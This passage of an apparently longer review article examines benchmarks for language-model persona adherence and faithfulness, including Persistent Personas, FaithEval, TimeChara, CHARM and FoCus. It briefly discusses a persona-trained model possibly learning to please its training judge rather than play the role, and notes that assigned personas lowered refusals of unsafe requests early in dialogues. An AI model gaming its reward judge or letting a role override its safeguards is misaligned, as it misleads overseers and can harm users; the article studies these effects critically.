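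The pair scores are a fairer comparison because they give half credit for ties. They still show large gains for the two smaller judges, but Qwen2.5 with PRISM leads GPT-5.4 by only two points on the hard set and trails it slightly on the easy one. Some of the answers counted as wrong in the hard set may also be acceptable. For example, a cheerful reply written for an extrovert could suit an agreeable person just as well.

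PRISM needs access to the judge model's probabilities, so it is easiest to use with open-weight models. It also does not check answers against the persona's biographical facts, which Li and colleagues treat as a separate problem. If Marsh, a widower, said in a suitably gruff voice that his wife was making supper, PRISM could still score him highly.

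## Persistent Personas: keeping a persona through a long dialogue

*Persona drift* occurs when a model adheres less to its persona as a conversation goes on. PersonaGym can't detect it because it asks each question separately. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) put a long dialogue before existing test questions to test the same model early and late in a conversation. They found that models playing fictional characters gradually went back to sounding like ordinary AI assistants, especially when users gave them tasks.

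### One dialogue, cut at ten points

The dialogues have 102 rounds, each with a user's message and the model's reply. Luz de Araujo and colleagues cut each dialogue at ten evenly spaced points, from no dialogue to the full 102 rounds. To test a model after 34 rounds, they give it the persona description, the first 34 rounds and one test question. The next question follows the same 34 rounds, without the previous question or its answer. Reusing the dialogue takes much less computation than generating a new one for every question. The method also works with any existing set of questions, including ones unrelated to personas.

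The personas are eight fictional characters: the boastful hunter Gaston, the spaceship computer HAL 9000, the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt, Michael Scott, Juno MacGuff, Blair Waldorf, Mary Sibley and Queen Catherine. A ninth condition, the *baseline*, has no persona. The seven models are Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion parameters), Qwen 3 (4 and 30 billion), Llama-Nemotron (8 and 49 billion) and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

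Each model takes part in two kinds of dialogue. In *persona-directed* dialogues, the user interviews the character with questions such as "Where did you grow up?" In *goal-oriented* dialogues, the user makes ordinary requests, such as a recipe for shortbread or a travel plan for Lyon. These requests come from PRISM, a dataset of real chatbot conversations unrelated to the scoring method of the same name. The user's messages are fixed in advance, so the dialogues are more like long questionnaires than conversations.

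| What is tested | Material | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Persona adherence during the dialogue | The model's replies in the dialogue | 1 to 5 for knowledge, style and staying in character |
| Personality | 44 interview questions | Distance from the character's known profile |
| Knowledge of the character | 129 to 272 questions per character | Share of answers preferred to a reference answer |
| General instruction following | 310 everyday tasks | Share of answers preferred to a reference answer |
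| Precise instruction following | 294 tasks from IFBench, with rules such as using four different conjunctions | Share that a script passes |
| Safety | 450 safe and unsafe requests from XSTest | Share refused |

An LLM judge, Selene Mini, scores everything except IFBench. One of the researchers checked 250 of its verdicts. On the five-point scales for replies in the dialogue, the judge and the researcher gave the same score 64% of the time and were within one point 94% of the time.

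### How far the characters faded

In goal-oriented dialogues, persona adherence was significantly worse by round 7 and did not recover. In the published charts, average scores fall by roughly two points on the five-point scale. In persona-directed dialogues, scores were significantly worse only in the last rounds.

Knowledge of the character declined sooner. The share of answers that the judge preferred to the reference fell from roughly 95% to roughly 80%, and it was already significantly lower at round 11, the first point tested after the start. It fell after both kinds of dialogue, with no significant difference between them. A model could therefore keep giving convincing interview answers while getting worse at specific questions about the character.

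This result also complicates the conclusion that tasks weaken a persona faster than interviews do. The scores for replies in the dialogue are based on answers to different questions, and a request for shortbread gives Gaston less reason to boast than a question about his childhood. When the models answered the same questions after both kinds of dialogue, the difference was much less clear. Their personality profiles were closer to the baseline after tasks than after interviews, but generally no further from the character's true profile. The type of question can't explain everything, since the two kinds of dialogue did not differ significantly until round 14. Most likely, a long run of tasks weakens the persona, and the effect is strongest when the user asks for another task.

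If a museum had a model play Edwin Marsh, the lighthouse keeper, a long interview with him would therefore reveal little about how well the model stays in character. Visitors' questions about train times and the café would be a harder test.

Larger models drifted less. Luz de Araujo and colleagues sorted the models into three size groups, with Gemini in the largest. With each step up in size, dialogue scores declined about 14 points less on a 100-point scale. The margin of error is wide, from 5 to 22 points, and even the largest models' scores declined significantly. All the dialogues fit within the models' context windows. The longest had 110,000 tokens, and the model that produced it can process 262,000.

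### Back to the default assistant

Luz de Araujo and colleagues have good evidence that a model that stops sounding like Gaston mostly returns to how it behaves without a persona, rather than becoming erratic. As the dialogues went on, the models' personality profiles moved away from the characters' and towards the baseline's.

The vocabulary changed in the same direction. The program Spotlight identified sets of words that distinguished persona answers from baseline answers at the start of the dialogue. For Gemini as Gaston, "magnificent" was typical of the persona, and the combination of "as", "an" and "AI" was typical of the baseline. Over the dialogue, the persona's word sets became rarer and the baseline's became more common. Erratic behavior could also make "magnificent" rarer, but there would be no particular reason to expect "as an AI" to become more common.

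By the last round, Spotlight found 41% fewer patterns that distinguished the two groups of answers, so the models had moved a long way towards their default behaviour without fully reaching it.

Safety changed in a similar way. Models with a persona refused fewer unsafe requests than the baseline at first, then refused more as the dialogue went on. At round 0, a Gemma model playing Michael Scott, the clueless boss from *The Office*, took a question about sniping a politician as a question about exposing one, while the baseline refused. Refusals of harmless requests rose after interviews but fell after tasks. After a full interview, Gemini as Juno MacGuff refused in character to give Minnie Mouse's address, whereas the baseline answered.

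The usual explanation for drift is that the persona description becomes a shrinking share of the text the model processes. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis about attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier piece of text influences the next word. Luz de Araujo and colleagues report results compatible with this hypothesis, but they measured only the models' outputs and didn't test the cause.

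### What the baseline adds

Without a baseline, a change over 102 rounds could come from either the persona or the length of the dialogue. In goal-oriented dialogues, for example, the quality of answers to general instructions rose at first and then fell in the later rounds. It also fell for the baseline, so losing or keeping a persona can't be the whole reason for the decline.

The default behaviour can also change during a conversation, so it is important to run the baseline through the same dialogues. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) uses "persona drift" to mean a model moving away from the assistant personality its developer gave it. It cites a 2024 study by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself.

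*SPASM* (2026) measures drift by asking a simulated person the same questions before and during a dialogue, converting the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and calculating the distance between each new answer and the original. This needs no judge, but it measures change rather than error, so a model that got the persona wrong from the start and never changed would have a drift of zero.

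### Is there a trade-off with following instructions?

Luz de Araujo and colleagues conclude that models trade off keeping a persona against following instructions. The comparison with the baseline supports part of this, since the same models did worse overall on the same tasks with a persona than without one. In persona-directed dialogues, general instruction following improved towards the baseline's level as the persona faded.

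There is weaker evidence that each loss of persona adherence improves instruction following. IFBench accuracy didn't improve as persona adherence declined, and late in the goal-oriented dialogues, general instruction following declined too. Larger models also kept their personas better while having a smaller gap to the baseline, so the performance lost by using a persona isn't fixed.

The two instruction tests also differ in reliability. On general tasks, the judge and the researcher preferred the same answer only 58% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. Luz de Araujo and colleagues attribute this to pairs in which both answers were equally good or bad. The judge's instructions also mention consistency with the character, although accuracy comes first. IFBench has neither problem because a script checks the rules, but its differences were small, and all the averages fell between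 about 23% and 27%. The safest conclusion is that assigning one of these characters made the models somewhat worse at following instructions.

### Three measures of consistency

Abdulhai and colleagues tried to prevent drift by training the models. They wanted language models to stand in for people when researchers develop AI tutors and therapists, but found that simulated patients with depression were often "cured" after a few turns. Their models play a conversation partner, a student with a preferred way of learning, or a patient in therapy, while another model plays the other speaker.

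An LLM judge, Llama 3.1 70B, scores the conversations for prompt-to-line consistency (agreement with the persona description) and line-to-line consistency (agreement with the speaker's earlier lines). For the third measure, Q&A consistency, the model answers five multiple-choice questions about the persona, such as who Marsh lives with, at each point in the conversation. The score is the share of all its answers that match the description.

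In longer conversations, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B tended to become less consistent with their personas but more consistent with their own earlier statements. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that lines that depart from the persona often agree with one another. In one of their examples, a model assigned to play Ethan, who works on sustainability at a brewery in Wisconsin, introduces itself as a search-and-rescue worker from the Pacific Northwest. It then tells a story about a rescue, which is consistent with that introduction but not with the assigned persona.

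Drift also depended on the role. As conversation length increased from 10 to 60 lines, Llama 3.1 8B's prompt-to-line consistency fell from 0.74 to 0.57 when it played a patient, hardly changed when it played a student, and rose from 0.49 to 0.71 in open conversation.

### Training with the judge's score as a reward

Abdulhai and colleagues first used *supervised fine-tuning*, training a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to imitate about 39,000 lines of dialogue from three models. They then applied *reinforcement learning*, in which the model generates conversations, the judge scores each of its lines, and the PPO algorithm makes high-scoring lines more likely. The training is "multi-turn" because the model generates each line from the whole conversation so far. Any of the three measures could serve as the reward, but the experiments used prompt-to-line consistency, which the table shows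 after training.

| Role | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning only | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.994 |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.904 |

The paper's summary reports that the method cut inconsistency by over 55%. That figure seems to come from the conversation partner, whose consistency rose by 58.5% from its starting level. But its inconsistency fell by 95%, from 0.381 to 0.019. Inconsistency fell by 97% for the student and 72% for the patient.

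Reinforcement learning contributed little to the improvement in the conversation partner role, since imitation alone reached 0.980. Two of the three models that wrote the training dialogue were much more consistent in this role than the untrained Llama, so Llama may have improved by imitating better examples. For the student and the patient, almost all of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

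### Testing on the measure used for training

The same judge provided the training reward and graded the trained model, using the same measure and personas from the existing set. The model can therefore raise its score by playing the persona better or by learning what the judge scores highly. For example, the judge evaluates each line without the rest of the conversation, so a model playing a patient could repeat the same symptom in every line without lowering its score. The judge could also penalise a patient for making believable progress, a problem that Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge.

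The judge's mistakes can also affect training, because the reward depends on its label and not on its explanation. For students, the judge has to answer YES if a line contradicts the persona and NO if it fits. In one published example, the judge explained that all five of a student's lines fit the persona but answered YES for three of them, and the conversation scored 0.4. In another, it twice explained that a line contradicted the persona but answered NO, and the conversation scored 1.0. A few examples can't establish how common such mix-ups are.

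Abdulhai and colleagues defend the judge by comparing it with thirty human raters. It agreed with them on 80% of verdicts on average, while the raters agreed with one another on 73%. This is reasonable support for using the judge on ordinary conversations, but weaker support for using it on a model trained to score well with it, because the training may have produced lines that the judge scores too highly.

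This worry is small for the conversation partner, because supervised fine-tuning achieved nearly the same score without using the judge's verdicts as a reward. It is greater for the student and the patient, whose gains came from the reward. A separate judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated the trained patient's conversations at 50% for coherence and 35% for informativeness, compared with 96% and 72% for the conversation partner. Without ratings from before the training, it is unclear whether the training did any damage. On a general test of instruction following, the trained model did about as well as the original.

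Abdulhai and colleagues report that human ratings support the improvement, but they give no scores. The model wasn't trained on the other two consistency measures, so they would have been a useful check, but the published results after training cover only prompt-to-line consistency. A stronger test would use new personas, a different judge and human raters who compare conversations from before and after training. When Kim and colleagues later interrogated eight groups of simulated people, the model from this project was in one of the two lowest-scoring groups.

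## FaithEval and TimeChara: when the true answer is the wrong one

FaithEval and TimeChara can both count a true answer as wrong, because they sometimes require a model to leave out accurate information. FaithEval gives the model a passage that is incomplete, inconsistent or false, and the model has to answer from that passage. In TimeChara, the model plays a character partway through a novel and mustn't reveal what happens later.

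### Three kinds of faulty passage

For *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024) assembled about 4,900 questions, each with a passage of several paragraphs. They started from existing question sets and had GPT-4o write or alter the passages.

| Passage | Questions | How GPT-4o made it | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | 2,400 | Removed the evidence for the answer | "unknown" |
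| Inconsistent | 1,500 | Rewrote a passage to support an invented answer; the model then sees both versions | "conflict" |
| Counterfactual | 1,000 | Invented evidence for a wrong option in a school science question | The wrong option |

In one unanswerable item, the question is whether more people in Dallas carpooled or took public transport in 2009, but the passage has figures only for 2015. In an inconsistent item, two documents give different names for the tiger in the novel *Life of Pi*.

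One counterfactual item is based on a multiple-choice question about why a tree branch floats on water. The true answer is that wood is buoyant, but a passage written by GPT-4o attributes floating to magnetism, citing centuries of scientific observation and the practices of early Scandinavian shipbuilders. The prompt instructs the model to give the exact answer using only the passage, so "wood is magnetic" counts as correct and the true answer counts as wrong.

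For the other two types, the prompt also tells the model when to answer "unknown" or "conflict". A reply counts as correct if it contains the expected answer, so scoring needs no judge.

A second language model checked that each passage supported the intended answer and no other. Paid workers then reviewed the unanswerable and inconsistent passages. For the counterfactual passages, Ming and colleagues only checked that the words of the answer appeared in the text. People had almost always agreed with that check in an earlier pilot.

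### Results from 2024

Ming and colleagues tested 18 models, all now old. The table shows accuracy in percent for seven of them on the first two tasks and their rank on the third.

| Model | Unanswerable | Inconsistent | Counterfactual (rank of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1 | 94.4 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 59.7 | 93.2 | 17 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 54.6 | 24.9 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.9 | 56.3 | 15 |
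| GPT-4 Turbo | 46.8 | 85.5 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6 | 37.2 | 6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6.3 | 2.6 | 1 |

GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly without a passage. When shown a false passage, it gave the passage's answer only 47.5% of the time, while people did so 95% of the time on a sample.

Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, came first on counterfactual passages and last on the other two tasks. It probably followed false passages because it had less knowledge that contradicted them, or because it follows any passage it is given, rather than because it was careful. Knowledgeable models can follow false passages too, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. An average over the three tasks would hide each model's weaknesses.

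A model that always replied "unknown" would get full marks on the unanswerable task. Ming and colleagues therefore also report scores on the original passages, where Phi-3-medium reached 75.8%, compared with 7.4% once the evidence was gone. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) builds this comparison into its definition of faithfulness. Each question comes with one passage that contains the key information and one that doesn't, and a faithful model has to answer from the first and abstain on the second. A correct answer to the second is a warning sign, because the model may have taken it from memory.

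Telling models to look for problems also reduced their accuracy on ordinary, consistent passages. When Ming and colleagues added the "conflict" instruction, accuracy on these passages fell from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o.

### Later work on conflicting sources

Other researchers have since put FaithEval into larger test suites. *aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety and security tests, uses all three tasks. *Thomson* (2026) uses only the unanswerable and inconsistent items and relates them to legal work, where a model needs to flag incomplete case files and conflicting documents. The counterfactual items, such as one based on the premise that wood is magnetic, seem less relevant to that work.

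Other methods try to make models rely more on the passage. The method in *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) raises the probability of words that appear in the passage as the model writes. With Llama 2 13B, one version reached 64.0% accuracy when the passage agreed with the model's memory, but only 11.1% when the passage contained a conflicting fact. AdaCAD, an older method that compares the model's predictions with and without the passage, scored 39.7% when they agreed and 74.2% when they conflicted. Accuracy on passages that agree with the model's memory is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy on passages that conflict with it.

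High scores on artificial conflicts may not carry over to real documents either. *CUB* (2025) tested seven methods for improving the use of supplied text on nine models and found that many performed better on simple synthetic data than on more realistic examples. FaithEval's passages are longer and more coherent than those made by swapping one name for another, but a language model wrote or altered them.

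### Should a model repeat a false passage?

The case for following the passage is that the model's memory may be wrong. *From Internal Conflict to Contextual Adaptation of Language Models* (2024) points out that this memory can contain misinformation, biases and outdated facts. People often supply a document, such as a contract or a patient's record, because the model can't know its contents. If the model replaces an unusual clause in a contract with a more typical one, the answer is useless.

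One objection is that a model that stays faithful to a false text may leave the user believing something false. A system that searches the web can retrieve a hoax, and a model that recognises the hoax should not repeat it without comment. Factual accuracy and faithfulness to the supplied text can also conflict in training. Bang and colleagues note that developers currently put factual accuracy first, which makes counterfactual passages especially hard for models. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?*, warn that methods for making models more factual can make them less faithful to the text they are given.

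Whether a model should defer to a document depends largely on which is more likely to be right. The case for deferring is weakest for FaithEval's counterfactual items, which come from school science. A good model can almost always answer them correctly without the passage, and the passage is always false. A model that won't say wood is magnetic may still report an odd contract clause correctly, because it has no strong prior about the clause. A low score does show that the model didn't follow an explicit instruction to use only the passage.

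A model can also report what the passage says and flag the error. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, argue that a model should recognise such a conflict and pinpoint the information in dispute. Asked about the lighthouse, it could reply that the leaflet gives 1874, but this looks like a misprint for 1847. This seems the best default unless the user wants only one of the two answers.

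FaithEval's scoring would accept such a reply on some tasks but not others:

- **Counterfactual.** "According to the passage, wood is magnetic, but wood actually floats because it is buoyant" should pass, because it contains the expected answer. So should a reply that calls it a myth that wood is magnetic, although that reply rejects the passage. The request for an exact answer discourages both.
- **Inconsistent.** A reply that gives both names for the tiger and says which document each comes from would fail, unless it also included "conflict" or, under a more lenient rule, a phrase such as "two answers".
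- **Unanswerable.** "The passage has no figures for 2009, but I believe more people carpooled" would fail under the strict rule, which requires the word "unknown".

The lenient rule for unanswerable questions accepts any reply containing "not", a word that can easily appear in a wrong answer. The rule made little difference to most models' scores but raised Phi-3-medium's from 7.4% to 25.3%. A better test would give separate scores for reporting the passage correctly and for flagging the problem.

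### How TimeChara limits a character's knowledge

A persona can also require a model to set its knowledge aside. *TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) places characters at specific points in their stories, such as Hermione Granger at Christmas in her first year at school. CharacterEval and CoSER also use fictional characters, but TimeChara concentrates on what a character could know by that point. One practical reason is to avoid spoilers for people who haven't finished the books.

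The benchmark covers 14 characters from the *Harry Potter*, *Lord of the Rings*, *Twilight* and *Hunger Games* series. Ahn and colleagues generated its 10,895 items in four steps:

1. They collected scenes from the books. The *Harry Potter* scenes, more than half of the total, came from an existing dataset, and GPT-4 Turbo extracted the rest. GPT-4 then summarised the event in each scene in one sentence and listed who was there.
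2. They turned the summaries into questions. Some follow one of 18 templates, such as "Were you present as…", and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the rest. Some contain a deliberate mistake, such as asking why Professor Snape gave Harry a broomstick that really came from Professor McGonagall.
3. They paired each question with a character and a date. The chapter numbers show whether the event has happened yet, and the list of participants shows whether the character was there.
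4. GPT-4 wrote a model answer for each item. The researchers also reviewed the material by hand, discarding about 16% of the event summaries and 22% of the questions with deliberate mistakes.

The same event can appear in many items because changing the character or date can change the correct answer. In the second *Harry Potter* book, for example, Harry and Ron fly to school in an enchanted car after a magical barrier at the railway station blocks them. Hermione is not with them because she has already caught the train.

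| Character and date | Question | Correct answer | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry, end of first year | How did you feel when Harry and Ron took the car? | He doesn't know what the interviewer means | Future |
| Ron, Halloween of second year | The same | He was there and describes it | Past, present |
| Hermione, Halloween of second year | The same | She wasn't there | Past, absent |
| Harry, end of second year | Why did they take the car? | The barrier was closed | Past, general |
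| Harry, end of second year | Why did they consider swimming to school? | They didn't; they flew | Past, general (false premise) |

A reply counts as a *character hallucination* if it contradicts what the character knows at that moment. It can do this by revealing future events, claiming the character witnessed an event they missed, denying they were at one they attended, or getting past events wrong. GPT-4 Turbo scores each reply 0 or 1, using a note on what the character should and shouldn't know. It separately rates how well the reply fits the character's personality, from 1 to 7.

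### Results by type of question

The main experiment used 600 items. The table shows the percentage of replies without a character hallucination.

| Model | Future | Past, absent | Past, present | Past, general | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 44.5 | 53.0 | 63.0 | 38.0 | 46.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 | 41.5 | 44.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 46.5 | 75.0 | 90.0 | 59.0 | 62.7 |
| GPT-4o | 46.0 | 74.0 | 90.0 | 65.5 | 64.5 |

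The three OpenAI models did well on questions about events their characters had attended, but failed more than half of the questions about their characters' futures, despite an instruction in the prompt not to mention anything later than the character's date. The general questions were hard mainly because some had deliberately false premises. GPT-4 Turbo got 74% of the questions with true premises right, and 44% of those with false ones.

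GPT-4 Turbo did much better when the event in question was far in the character's future. On 15 questions about the last *Harry Potter* book, it made no errors when the character was at least four years before the event, but it was right only 46.7% of the time when the character was in the same school year as the event. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that tests with large time gaps, such as asking Beethoven about computer programming, are too easy.

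Supplying relevant passages from the novels can improve a model's command of the facts but make it worse at playing a character. It raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on general questions about the past from 59% to 72%, but lowered its score on questions about the future from 46.5% to 33.5%.

Ahn and colleagues had more success with a method in which the model first works out when the event happened and whether the character was there, then gets a hint, such as a warning that the event is still to come. GPT-4o's score on questions about future events rose from 46% to 94.5%, so the model often had the knowledge it needed to avoid revealing them. Its score on events the character had attended fell from 90% to 83% because some of the hints were wrong.

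Its personality rating also fell slightly, from 6.26 to 6.02. Ahn and colleagues think the judge gave higher ratings to characters who talked freely, even about things they couldn't know. If so, a benchmark that scored only personality would give higher scores to models that reveal later events in the story.

Human raters largely agreed with the judge about knowledge. Of GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary replies to 50 items, the judge accepted 33 and the raters accepted an average of 31.5. Only 12 of the items concerned the future, the hardest type, so the check provides little evidence about that type.

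### CHARM: recognising a limit and ignoring it

Newer tests check whether characters decline questions outside their knowledge. *Staying In Character* (2026) introduces KBF-QA, which has 4,386 multiple-choice questions based on eight novels. The character could know the answer to 2,442 of them and should refuse the other 1,944, so a model can't do well by refusing everything.

In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) studied why models fail to refuse. Their 40 characters, half real and half fictional, come from the English-speaking world, Spain, China, South Korea and Indonesia. The questions are about either modern things that a historical character couldn't know or people from outside the character's world.

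Each subject comes up in two separate runs. In one, Edwin Marsh, the lighthouse keeper of 1890, might be asked whether he has heard of a microwave oven. The correct answer is "No". In the other, he would be asked how a microwave oven heats food, with four possible answers and the option of declining, which is the correct choice. A *compliance gap* occurs when the model says "No" in the first run but answers the question in the second. Han and colleagues call failing both a *recognition failure*.

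| Model | Recognised the limit (%) | Declined to answer (%) | Compliance gap (%) | Recognition failure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0 | 64.4 | 33.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 59.5 | 24.7 | 15.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9 | 45.2 | 50.3 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87.8 | 41.1 | 37.4 | 21.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1 | 37.5 | 52.0 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o | 91.3 | 18.9 | 72.1 | 8.9 |

For all six models, the compliance gap was larger than the recognition failure rate. The models could usually identify where the character's knowledge ended, but their answers didn't reflect it.

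Han and colleagues then tested whether the models were drawing on real knowledge. When a model had recognised the limit on a question about a person from another world and then picked the true answer, they asked it about that person again, this time while it played that person. GPT-5.5 confirmed the fact in 510 of 519 cases, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 388.

This explanation fits GPT-4o less well. It had the largest compliance gap but picked the true answer in only 60 of these cases. The published rates imply that it answered at least 370 such questions despite recognising the limit of the character's knowledge, so most of those answers were false. A character who didn't know the answer might also guess wrong, but CHARM counts a wrong guess as a failure.

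CHARM also has the loophole that KBF-QA closes. The correct response is always "No" or a refusal, so a model that knew nothing and declined every question would get a perfect score. A list of possible answers may also lead a model to choose one when it would have said it didn't know in an open conversation.

### Secrets in the prompt

Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, avoids both problems by letting characters speak freely and including facts they are allowed to know. The prompt, rather than the model's memory, supplies the facts a character must not know. In one scene, two mechanics mention in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse, and a companion asks a character who knows no Spanish what the mechanics said.

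Each of the 480 scenes has a twin with a different hidden fact. To correct for lucky guesses, the leak score is the percentage of replies that mention the scene's own fact minus the percentage that mention the twin's. Eleven open-weight models averaged 67 points when the character couldn't understand the speech and 72 when the character couldn't hear it. As in CHARM, most of the models could correctly identify what the character had perceived.

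Newer commercial models did far better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 had leak scores of at most 1 point, and Claude Opus 5.5 at most 5.4, while all four still shared permitted information in about 99% of replies. But a low leak score could depend on how the prompt was written. Changing the layout, character description and wording raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 0.5 to 13.

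Leaving out whatever the character couldn't perceive stopped the leaks. If the lighthouse leaflet describes the station's conversion to electricity in the 1920s, a developer can remove that paragraph before the model plays Marsh. This doesn't work for TimeChara or CHARM, because a developer can't remove the ending of *Harry Potter* from a model's memory as easily.

### How an ordinary fact-checker would score the answers

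An ordinary fact-checker would reject some of the best answers on both FaithEval and TimeChara, because it compares answers with the world or, for a fictional character, with the complete novels.

| Question | Correct answer on the test | Fact-checker's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| FaithEval: Why does a branch float? | Wood is magnetic | Error |
| FaithEval: Did more people in Dallas carpool or use public transport in 2009? | Unknown | Omission |
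| TimeChara: Who is your wife? (to Harry in his first year) | He doesn't know of one | Omission: he marries Ginny Weasley |

It would also accept "wood is buoyant" and "Ginny Weasley", although both fail here. A test such as FACTS Parametric, which counts declining to answer as a miss, would penalise the last two correct answers as if they were wrong.

The disagreement doesn't affect every item. Ron's memory of the flying car is correct by either standard, and questions about the future make up only 27% of TimeChara. But the models did worst on those questions, so an ordinary fact-checker would hide the main weakness that Ahn and colleagues found.

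The remedy is to tell the checker what limits the model was given. On 300 human-labelled replies, TimeChara's judges were much more accurate when they had the note on what the character should know. Chapter numbers supply most of that information for a published novel, but for an invented person like Marsh, someone would have to decide what a lighthouse keeper could have heard by 1890.

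## FoCus and PICon: testing persona and fact together

Most benchmarks measure either persona consistency or factual faithfulness, so anyone interested in both has to combine results from different prompts. A few tests measure both in the same conversation. They differ in whether the persona belongs to the model or the user, and in what they treat as a fact.

### FoCus: a guide who knows the visitor

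*Call for Customized Conversation* (Jang, Lim and colleagues, 2021) introduced FoCus, a dataset of 14,452 conversations about landmarks. In each one, a person asks about a place and a machine answers from the place's Wikipedia page. The machine also has five sentences about the person, such as "I am from Australia", and should use them where they help. In one conversation, it recommends Universal Studios to someone who enjoys attractions.

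The persona in FoCus describes the user, and the model doesn't play a character. In the lighthouse example, the museum's model would have the leaflet and a few notes about the visitor, but no instruction to play Edwin Marsh.

For each conversation, one paid worker wrote both sides and marked the sentences that each answer drew on. FoCus uses these marks for two selection scores:

- **Persona accuracy**: for each of the five sentences about the user, the model decides whether the next answer should draw on it.
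- **Knowledge accuracy**: the model picks the passage that the answer needs from ten candidates. The wrong ones come from pages about other landmarks.

A model can do well on either persona or fact and badly on the other. In one conversation, an Australian user asks about Thorps Building, a heritage-listed commercial building. Jang and colleagues trained one version of BART, a small language model, to select persona sentences but not knowledge, and it called the building "a historic burial ground located in Australia where you are from". A version trained on both tasks described the building correctly and mentioned the user's interests.

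Persona accuracy is hard to interpret. All six models trained on persona selection scored exactly 67.83%, which suggests that they gave the same pattern of answers regardless of the question. Lim, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *You Truly Understand What I Need*, found that two versions of their system tended to predict that an answer needed none of the persona sentences. One of them had an accuracy of 88.1% but an F1 score of only 38.2%. Just under half of the answers in FoCus use the persona. If each of those draws on one or two of the five persona sentences, a model that marked every sentence as unused would be right 80% to 90% of the time. The best persona accuracy that Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) report in *PK-ICR*, 91.6%, is only slightly higher.

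Knowledge accuracy has become too easy. Lim and colleagues' system reached 99.2%, but it only had to recognise which passage was about the right landmark. The persona sentences also help to identify the landmark, because the workers wrote many of them from keywords in its Wikipedia page. For example, "I wish to visit Queensland" is a useful hint when the other passages describe places elsewhere. Before any training on FoCus, Oh and colleagues' system found the right passage 79.3% of the time from the conversation alone and 84.6% from the persona alone.

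Neither selection score covers the answer the model then writes. FoCus scores that answer mainly by how closely its wording matches the worker's answer, which is a poor measure of whether the facts or the persona details are right. Other researchers have used only one half of the dataset. *P5* (2023) uses the persona sentences without the knowledge, while *Post-hoc Utterance Refining Method by Entity Mining for Faithful Knowledge Grounded Conversations* (2024) uses FoCus to study faithfulness to the knowledge.

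### ConsisTest: asking for facts already stated

Lotfi, De Bruyn and colleagues (2022), in *What Was Your Name Again?*, return to personas that the model plays. Their benchmark, ConsisTest, takes conversations from PersonaChat and adds direct questions whose answers are already in the model's persona description or its own earlier lines. In one example, a model playing a golfer named Paul replies "my name is luna" when a user named Luna asks for its name again.

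Lotfi and colleagues call this a test of factual consistency, but the facts all come from the prompt, so it doesn't test whether answers agree with the real world. It tests persona adherence with questions about the description and self-consistency with questions about earlier lines.

The benchmark has 18,633 items, in which a question comes either straight after the relevant fact or two turns later. The scoring depends on the type of question:

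- **Open questions** earn the share of the answer's key words that appear in the reply. If the model's cats are Snow and Winter, a reply that names only Winter gets half marks. A natural language inference classifier reduces the score to zero if the reply contradicts the fact.
- **Yes/no questions** are right or wrong. Fixed rules check whether the reply opens with the correct short answer, and the classifier checks the rest.

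A reply of "I don't know" scores zero because the prompt always contains the answer. On 1,000 replies, the method's average score was 0.640, close to the human raters' average of 0.645.

Lotfi and colleagues studied BART-base, which has only 140 million parameters, so its scores are no guide to current models. The model did much better on its persona description than on its own earlier lines. To find out why, the researchers gave it the relevant fact as a clean sentence, which they put in different places.

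| What the model received | Persona: open | Persona: yes/no | Earlier lines: open | Earlier lines: yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ordinary prompt | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Only the fact and the question | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| The fact after the persona description | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| The fact before the persona description | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

When the model was given only the fact and the question, the gap almost disappeared, so the questions about earlier lines weren't much harder in themselves. The model had trouble finding the fact in the conversation, and it used facts at the start of the prompt more reliably than those further down. Two models with the same knowledge of a persona could therefore score differently because their prompts are laid out differently.

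The yes/no questions revealed contradictions within a single reply. A model that had said it worked at a school might answer "yes I work at a school" when asked whether it worked at a bar. BART-base got 12% of persona questions wrong when the correct answer was "yes" and 35% when it was "no". In 87% of these errors, the "yes" or "no" was wrong, often followed by a correct statement. A checker that compared only the statement with the persona would miss these contradictions.

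### Later tests that separate the scores

*When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tests how a record of past conversations with a user affects a model's answers. Its benchmark, PFQABench, has 1,000 questions for 500 users. Half can be answered only from the user's history, and half are general factual questions whose answers shouldn't depend on it. An LLM judge scores accuracy on each half, and the overall score is the average of the two.

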